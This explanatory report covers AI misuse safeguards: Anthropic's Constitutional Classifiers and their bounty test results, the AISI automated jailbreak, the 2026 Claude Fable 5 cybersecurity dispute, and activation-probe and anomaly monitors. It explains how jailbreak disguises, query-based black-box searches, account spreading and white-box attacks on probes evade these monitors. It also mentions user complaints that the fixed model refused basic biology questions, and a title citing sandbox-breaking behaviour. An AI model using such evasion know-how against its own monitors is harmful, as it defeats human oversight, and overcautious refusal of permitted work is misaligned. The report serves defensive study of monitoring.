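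These disguises made the model less useful to the attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 paper on the successor system, measured how two of them affected Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that, given this difference, attackers might find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

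Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the prompt as the model writes it. This gives the monitor some of the information that the prompt-injection detectors lacked. Monitoring took half again as much compute, because a larger classifier now had to process every answer.

To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front, in a two-stage cascade. If the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cheap one costs about a third of a unit and passes on about 10% of traffic. The average cost is then

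1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

and the cheap classifier accounts for 77% of it. The final system replaces the cheap classifier with an activation probe, which costs almost nothing because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average cost falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's, since the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the computing cost of running a model.

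### Testing the four systems

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack all four designs. It counted an attack as a high-risk finding if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per million queries | Monitoring cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
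| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and clear, but the gains in robustness are less certain because there were so few findings. If the final system were as vulnerable as the original one, chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had eight findings in 993,000 queries, and the corresponding figure for them is about 4%. The data therefore support the claim that exchange classifiers are harder to evade, but not that the final system is the most robust of the three. Both calculations assume that each query was equally likely to lead to a finding, although Anthropic changed the rewards and half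 of the questions between programmes.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% reduction from the original 0.38%. The 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic also rebuilt the older design for this comparison, and the rebuilt version refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Most of the reduction therefore seems to have come from something other than the new architecture, such as better training data or different thresholds.

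Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The bounty programme for the two-stage cascade also found none that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper. A bounty programme can therefore miss attacks that a more capable team would find, and the final system was tested in the same kind of programme.

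### Comparing the two sets of tests

Adaptive attackers defeated nearly every defence in one study and almost none in the other, but the two studies used very different tests.

| | Detectors in the twelve-defence study | Constitutional Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers saw | Automated attacks saw the detector's score and verdict; people watched the agent act | Whether the system answered, plus some feedback on graded reports |
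| What counted as success | One unwanted action in one scenario | Detailed answers to most or all of eight to ten questions |
| Effort | Up to 800 automated queries per scenario, and a contest with over 500 people | Thousands of hours of human work in 2025, and 1,736 hours on the final system |
| Money | $20,000 in prizes | $95,000 paid in 2025; later rewards of up to $35,000 |
| Who ran the tests | Researchers attacking defences built mostly by others | The developer, using paid outsiders |

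The definition of success probably matters most. More than 30 of the 2025 reports contained answers to the easiest weapons question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, and four contained answers to the hardest. If one success per question had been enough, as it was in each AgentDojo scenario, Anthropic's prototype would have failed on every question. Attackers in the twelve-defence study did not have to find one input that worked across most scenarios.

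Weapons content is easier to detect than planted requests, because detailed instructions for making a weapon are recognisable whoever asks for them, while a planted request to send an email may be identical to a genuine one. This is especially true when the classifier reads the answer, which has to contain the harmful information to be of any use. Anthropic's classifiers were also much larger than BERT, and larger classifiers were more robust in Anthropic's experiments.

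Neither set of testers was obviously more independent. Nasr and colleagues work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among other organisations, and set out to show that existing evaluations were too weak. Anthropic had a commercial interest in a good result, but it paid people to look for failures and published the ones they found. Its results are good evidence that the classifiers hold up against skilled individuals working for days or weeks, but they provide much less evidence about how the classifiers would perform against a well-resourced team that can automate its search.

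### An automated attack on the strongest guards

In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which reports automated attacks that produced universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers and for the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. The attacker had black-box access and learned only whether the system had blocked each input, so hiding the classifiers' scores was not enough to prevent the attack. AISI doesn't specify which version of Constitutional Classifiers it tested. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak.

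AISI graded answers to biological misuse questions by how many of the expected technical details they contained. Against Constitutional Classifiers, the jailbreaks raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with additional prompting. Against GPT-5's classifier, the average was 75.6%. The jailbreaks also worked on questions that AISI hadn't used to develop them.

Few attackers could carry out this attack today. AISI needed months of research, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help. AISI also found the classifiers much harder to get past than the main models' own refusals, which it bypassed with a basic, known jailbreak.

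The attack took about 660,000 queries against Constitutional Classifiers and 800,000 against GPT-5's classifier, and AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary customer who sent 660,000 queries to a system with a 0.05% flag rate would expect about 330 flags, but an attacker would get 66,000 if the system blocked even a tenth of the same number of queries. AISI therefore recommends monitoring patterns across many interactions, and doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have added protections against this particular attack.

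An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts to avoid attention, so an operator would also need a way to link those accounts.

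## The 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers

A guard classifier can recognise instructions for a chemical weapon regardless of who asks for them. Cybersecurity is harder because attackers and defenders want much of the same help. A company looks for flaws in its own software to fix them, and someone planning to break into that company starts by looking for the same flaws. Both may send the same request and get the same answer. In June 2026, a dispute over such requests took Anthropic's newest model offline three days after its release.

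### Release and suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and conceded that some of the flagged requests would be harmless.

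Testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. In a static test, an outside partner also sent harmful single requests, some using 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AISI, which could adapt its attacks, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing window. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports, citing Anthropic's model card, that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

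On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, the US had never used export controls to halt public access to a commercial AI model.

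The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

### The competing accounts

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side on social media. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the government and Anthropic had reported a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote. He thought it inconsistent for a company known for its concern about safety to dismiss a jailbreak as not serious.

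Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the Treasury Secretary and other officials that the researchers had obtained information useful for cyberattacks, IBTimes UK reports. It was unclear whether the government had requested the tests. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often consult the company about security risks. Critics questioned Amazon's role because it competes with Anthropic for business customers. But Amazon is also Anthropic's largest investor, with $13 billion committed, so it had a lot to lose from the suspension.

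Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. It complained that the order gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the flaws as minor and previously known, and argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

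Further tests supported Anthropic's position on the flaws themselves. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

These comparisons are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what Fable 5 could do with the bypass, because if the flaws were easy to find, a weaker model's success with them doesn't show whether Fable 5 would have found harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its account includes no results for more difficult software.

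The government's caution is easier to understand given what officials knew on 12 June. They knew of a working bypass for a model whose unrestricted version Anthropic had advertised as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world, and they had little evidence that the bypass was narrow besides Anthropic's assurance. But they never published a technical case for the order, so outsiders can't check whether they had stronger evidence. Two weeks later, CNAS still described the severity as contested.

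Some security professionals objected that the order would mainly hurt defenders. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, the signers of an open letter argued that the order took away defensive tools while adversaries could keep using models whose weights anyone can download. Stokel-Walker (2026) raised the same concern in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*.

### Requests with two uses

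In July Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are trained to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
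| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Penetration testers and attackers do much the same work, but testers have the system owner's permission. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authority. A classifier that reads only the conversation can judge both only from what the user says. If a tester and an attacker write identical text, no threshold can separate them, as with the planted workplace notes that defeated prompt-injection detectors.

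For finding flaws, Anthropic therefore draws the line by how much the model adds to what attackers already have. This is a sensible measure of risk, but it is hard for a classifier to apply because nobody can tell from a request to review code whether the code contains a flaw that only Fable 5 would notice. The line also moves whenever another company releases a better model.

### The safety margin

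Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin is meant to leave someone who gets slightly past the classifier with only harmless or borderline help.

A simple scale illustrates the effect. Suppose each request has a danger r between 0 and 10. Requests below 5 are harmless, those from 5 to 8 are borderline, and those at 8 or above would give real help to an attacker. The classifier's score normally equals r, and it blocks a request when the score reaches t. A jailbreak disguises the request and lowers its score by k, so the request gets through if

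r − k < t, or equivalently r < t + k.

An attacker who wants real help therefore needs a disguise stronger than 8 − t. The safety margin is the harmless part of the blocked region, and its width is 5 − t.

To illustrate the drawback with invented figures, suppose that half of all legitimate requests have a danger of at least 1, a quarter have at least 2, and the share halves with each further point.

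| Boundary t | Safety margin | Legitimate requests blocked | What a disguise of strength 2 reaches | What a disguise of strength 4 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3.1% | Borderline (below 7) | Harmful (below 9) |
| 4 | 1 | 6.3% | Borderline (below 6) | Borderline (below 8) |
| 3 | 2 | 12.5% | Harmless (below 5) | Borderline (below 7) |
| 2 | 3 | 25% | Harmless (below 4) | Borderline (below 6) |

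Each extra point of margin, gained by lowering the classifier's threshold, forces an attacker to use a stronger disguise but doubles the number of legitimate requests that the classifier blocks. Each false positive inconveniences Fable 5's users less than it would under most monitors, because they still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

Because of the margin, a successful bypass may reach only debugging help that Anthropic would have preferred to allow, whereas without it any bypass would reach something at least borderline. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category. Sacks treated the bypass itself as the failure, while Anthropic looked at what came through. I think Anthropic has the better measure of harm, but outsiders can't see where the boundary lies, so they have to rely on the company to say whether a bypass was minor.

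The exploit demonstration fits Anthropic's description less well than the rest of Amazon's report. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 is supposed to block. Other models could write the same code, which suggests that it did no harm, but not that the classifier worked as intended.

A margin only helps if disguises are weak, and nothing guarantees that they are. No reasonable margin would have stopped the Cylance bypass, for example. The scale also doesn't measure how many dangerous tasks a jailbreak works for. A jailbreak that works for hundreds could have the same k as one that works for a single task, even though it is much more serious.

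### The return and the new classifier

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon described. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the output in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

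The 99% figure is a static result, like the spam filters' recovery after retraining. It confirms that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but it is of little use for predicting the next one.

Anthropic admitted that the fix also made false positives more common in routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much. Within days, some users complained that the model had become worse, with more restrictions on coding and refusals of basic biology questions. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique had produced only routine defensive work, so the new classifier mostly widened the safety margin. Accepting more false positives was reasonable to get the model back, but the change probably made users safer only to the extent that the same technique could have led to something worse.

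Anthropic completed the repair in under three weeks and wants to respond faster to serious cases. It has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also opened a programme that lets anyone report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* considers the programme unusually open, because researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. But the programme pays nothing and excludes other subjects, such as biological weapons.

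### Keeping records for 30 days

Quick repairs depend on noticing attacks, and some attacks, like AISI's automated one in February, can be noticed only by looking across many requests. Anthropic therefore requires customers of its Mythos-class models to let it keep their prompts and answers for at least 30 days. It says it won't train models on this data and that it logs all human access to it.

The records also make slower monitoring possible. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system prompts the model that wrote it to assess the conversation for possible harm and assign a priority for human review. On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones.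 It has also detected large-scale misuse that other methods missed. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, not true recall, because harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed aren't counted.

Retention is a burden for businesses that have promised their clients confidentiality, and Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but eligible customers can temporarily have nothing retained when they use the models for internal business applications. The company is introducing a system that keeps the records on infrastructure the customer controls. The real-time classifiers still check traffic from customers with the temporary exemption, but investigators have no stored conversations to search if an attack gets through.

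### A scale for severity

The dispute might have been shorter if both sides had agreed on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic proposed a scale on 30 June and published a fuller draft after Fable 5's return. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores four things:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
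- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

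Anthropic illustrates the last rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Amazon bypass would presumably score zero too, if Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in the report. The score therefore depends almost entirely on one comparison with other models, and a developer has an obvious interest in the outcome. The comparison has to cover what the jailbreak could unlock as well as what its discoverers tried.

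CNAS had suggested a similar scale a few days earlier, which would also consider whether a jailbreak works only in single exchanges or throughout long agent tasks. This matters because a cyberattack takes many steps. The more important difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do the scoring, by reproducing each reported jailbreak, testing it on models across the industry and assessing the risk. Their involvement would have addressed the main weakness in the public evidence about Fable 5, which is that nearly all of it comes from Anthropic.

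Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposed jailbreak scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate software flaws. Anthropic still called the jailbreak scale an early draft in late November, and there is no public sign that the other companies have adopted it.

Anthropic does use the scale's vocabulary. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor, reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". In June the company had said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The two statements are not directly comparable, and the newer one does not rule out jailbreaks below the top severity level.

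### Looser safeguards, from August to November

Anthropic has also tried to get around the problem of intent by checking who users are and limiting what they receive. Its Cyber Verification Program gives vetted security teams models with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers have been able to run Mythos 5 since August inside a tool that scans their own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. They can't instruct the model directly, so they can't ask it for an exploit. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a patch, as Anthropic notes elsewhere.

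Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, went further and let everyone use the model to find flaws in source code. That activity had been at the centre of the dispute less than three months earlier, and Fable 5.1 was more capable than the model the government had restricted. Fable 5.1 still routes requests for penetration testing and exploit development to weaker models.

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity classifiers than with Fable 5. Part of that reduction came from allowing something the old classifiers blocked, so it doesn't measure how much better the new ones are at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Commercial pressure probably contributed to the change. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes customers'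 requests to different AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

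If the two cybersecurity reductions compound, Fable 5.2 intervenes about 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% as often as Fable 5 did, but Anthropic measured the reductions on different products. On the invented scale, achieving this only by moving the boundary would mean raising it from 3 to about 5.6, which would use up the whole safety margin and let some borderline requests through. A more accurate classifier could achieve the same reduction and keep the margin. The number of blocked requests would fall by the same amount either way, so Anthropic's claim about robustness needs separate evidence from adaptive attacks on the new version.

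## Monitors that read a language model's internal activations

Classifiers like those on Fable 5 judge a request by its text. As the model that answers the request processes the same text, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. These activations carry whatever information the answer depends on, which presumably includes what the user is asking for. A monitor can read them while the model runs.

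One reason to monitor a language model's internal activations is that it takes little compute, as in Anthropic's two-stage system. Another is that the model has to decode a disguised request before it can answer, so the request's meaning may show up in the activations even if a small text classifier would miss it.

Researchers also hope that activations will reveal behaviour that is hard to see in text, such as deception. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea. They asked models moral questions, added a hint about the answer the user preferred, and trained monitors to predict whether the hint had changed the answer. One monitor read the model's activations from the original exchange, while the others read its activations as it processed an altered copy.

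With Qwen3-14B, the original activations gave an AUC of 0.96. Copies of the text that kept the exact wording but changed the format or added an instruction gave 0.95, and a paraphrase gave 0.88. The original activations did best on average in every setting, but beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. This weakens the idea that activations provide unique information about what a model did, at least for the study's two-option questions, which the models answered without reasoning first. The stronger practical reasons to use activation monitors are that they need little compute and make different mistakes from text classifiers.

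### Linear probes

The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe. If h is the list of activations at one token in one layer, the probe's score for that token is

s = w · h + b,

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. The score rises as the activations move in the direction w. Suppose there were only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A token with activations (3, 1) would score 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and a token with activations (1, 3) would score 2 − 3 − 1 = −2.

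The probe has to combine the scores of all the tokens in a prompt. The obvious method, averaging, fails on long prompts. Suppose each token in a harmful passage scores 4, each harmless token scores −2, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above 0. A prompt with 100 harmful tokens and 100 harmless ones averages 1, so the probe flags it. If the same passage appears in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average falls to −1.99, and the probe misses it. Adding ordinary text lowers the prompt's score, just as adding ordinary words lowered an email's score in spam filters.

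The probe could instead take the highest average score of any ten consecutive tokens. That would be 4 in both prompts, however much harmless text surrounds the passage. MalSets used a maximum for the same reason, but its guarantee does not apply here. A language model's activations at each token depend on the preceding text, so adding text before a harmful passage can change the passage's own scores.

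Taking the maximum also makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless ten-token stretch has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of setting off the probe.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) faced both problems at Google DeepMind, as they describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They wanted to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that accepts up to about a million tokens, for help with cyberattacks. Like Anthropic, they had to separate these requests from legitimate security work that looks very similar.

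Most of the probes were trained on 3,175 examples, none of them long, because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model. Nine test sets covered harmless coding requests, legitimate security questions, short and long attacks, conversations that gradually turned malicious, public jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had reworded. The long harmless prompts in these sets averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

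Besides the averaged linear probe, they tested an attention probe, an existing design that learns which tokens deserve the most weight. After a small network has converted the activations at token j into a shorter list y(j), each part of the probe, called a head, computes

Σⱼ aⱼ (v · y(j)), with aⱼ = exp(q · y(j)) / Σᵢ exp(q · y(i)),

where training chooses q and v. The weights aⱼ add up to 1, so a few harmful tokens still compete with all the others for a share.

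Their own MultiMax design replaces this weighted average with the highest value of v · y(j) at any token, then adds up the results from all heads. Another design computes the weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The team also searched about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Both designs they kept also relied on maximums.

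| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Public jailbreaks missed | Reworded attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
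| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Ten-token stretches | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Final AlphaEvolve design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error in the last column combines all nine test sets. It weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question least heavily. Each monitor has its own threshold, so the miss rates were not measured at the same false-positive rate.

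The ten-token design nearly solved the problem of long prompts without being trained on any. MultiMax missed even fewer long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, as expected from the arithmetic of maximums. No design was best on every test set, and none did well on reworded attacks.

Kramár and colleagues chose the ten-token design for further experiments. It flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of legitimate security questions. A company could not reasonably refuse that many requests, but it could send them to a second monitor.

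### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

The second monitor in the Gemini study was a language model with instructions to classify the prompt. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, so the team used the language model only when the probe was unsure. With two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, the system works as follows:

- If the probe's score is at most τ₁, the prompt counts as harmless.
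- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, the language model decides.
- If the score is at least τ₂, the system flags the prompt without consulting the language model.

Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either monitor achieved alone. The saving is clear, but the error bars were wide, so the ranking of the best combinations is uncertain.

These findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their probes are better suited to examining all traffic, including very long prompts, with little compute than to stopping someone who is studying the monitor.

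### Anthropic's findings on cost

Anthropic reached similar conclusions about compute a year earlier. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes to detect requests about biological weapons. The best linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model, and one of them added almost no computation. Retraining a copy of the main model's last layer worked better still, slightly outperforming a classifier that added 25% to the compute. The retrained layer added roughly 4%, a figure the team offered only as an illustration because the model's design is confidential.

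*Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates, using open models, that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Anthropic's newer probe reads the model's answers as well as the prompts, which complicates training. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to be suspicious of harmless openings. Anthropic therefore averages the score over 16 tokens and weights the training penalty at token t by

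exp(z(t)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)),

where z(t) is the averaged score. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can give the opening a low score without a penalty. A harmless exchange that gets a high score anywhere incurs a large penalty, which discourages false alarms.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, where people had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards, this probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe reads every layer, and probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is another reason to have it refer cases to a second stage instead of refusing them.

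### Why independent errors help

Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked much better than either alone. It also worked better than combining the Haiku classifier with another text classifier. To see why, consider the monitor in the worked example near the start, whose average scores for harmless and harmful inputs were four standard deviations apart. Suppose a designer averages its score with that of a second, equally good monitor. Let ρ be the correlation between the two scores among inputs of the same kind. Averaging leaves the distance between the two groups unchanged but reduces the standard deviation within each group from 1 to

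√((1 + ρ) / 2).

The table shows how many known attacks the combination would miss at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Correlation between the scores | Known attacks missed |
|---|---|
| 1 (the second monitor is a copy) | 4.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% |
| 0 (independent errors) | 0.04% |

However accurate a second monitor is, it can correct the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. If the two are independent, few attacks will look harmless to both. On the recorded exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, although all three were trained on much the same data. The best combination gave the probe and the Haiku classifier nearly equal weight. Anthropic chose the weights on the same exchanges it used for testing, so the measured gain is probably slightly too large.

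Independent errors also explain why a two-stage system tested in 2025 sometimes did better than its stronger classifier alone, even though the first stage, a probe, could clear prompts but not block them. Cunningham and colleagues think the probe was clearing harmless prompts that the stronger classifier would have flagged by mistake. They warn that the advantage may disappear if attackers find the probe easier to get past.

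All these measurements used attacks designed against other systems. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested a prompt-injection probe on a small model, Qwen3-4B, against an attacker with white-box access to the probe. At a 5% false-positive rate, the attack cut the probe's recall from 100% to 48%. The same inputs reduced the recall of Protect AI's text detector only from 62.5% to 60%.

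The attack on one kind of monitor did not automatically defeat the other, which is encouraging for anyone who runs both. But the attacker was targeting only the probe. An attacker who knew about both monitors would look for inputs that pass both, and Nasr and colleagues found that combining text detectors did not stop adaptive attacks. Independent errors make such inputs rarer, which should mean more work for the attacker, though nobody in these studies measured how much more.

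### Detecting unfamiliar activations

A linear probe needs examples of harm. An out-of-distribution detector needs only ordinary conversations, and flags anything whose activations look unlike them. It usually measures this with the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the average activation vector for ordinary conversations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together, the distance of a new vector h is

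d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

Suppose there are two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8 between them, so they usually rise and fall together. For h = (x, y), the formula becomes

d² = (x² + y² − 1.6xy) / 0.36.

| Activations | Straight-line distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| (2, −2) | 2.8 | 6.3 |

Both points are the same straight-line distance from the mean. But (2, 2) fits the usual pattern, while (2, −2) has one high value and one low one, which almost never happens in ordinary conversations. With a threshold of 3, the detector flags only (2, −2). The benign region is an ellipse stretched along the direction in which ordinary activations vary most.

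The Mahalanobis distance is closely related to the −log p(x) score that anomaly detectors use. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) explains that if ordinary activations follow a Gaussian distribution, a larger distance always means a lower probability density. In the example, (2, 2) is about 50 million times as likely as (2, −2). A designer can also fit a second distribution to harmful examples, as *TrajGuard* (2026) does to catch jailbreaks while a model writes its answer.

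Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether this kind of detector catches harm that a guard classifier was not trained on. Commercial guards are trained on so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find a new one, so the team trained its own guards on a deliberately narrow set of examples. It then tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that set, such as jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about tool use. It also translated harmless conversations into Swahili to see how the monitors handled benign but unfamiliar text.

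| Monitor, at 1% false positives on familiar conversations | Average recall on new kinds of harm | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One guard | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Five guards combined | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| The same, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Combining five guards did not help because their outputs were highly correlated. The Mahalanobis detector reads the guard's activations but responds to something different, so it added six percentage points. Recall on jailbreaks rose from 46% to 65%. Among the smallest models in the study, the best combination of a guard with detectors of unfamiliar input matched or beat a guard 20 times as large.

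The detector still missed more than 90% of the conversations in three of the seven test sets, including those with insecure code. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training, so a conversation may look strange to a person and still produce ordinary activations.

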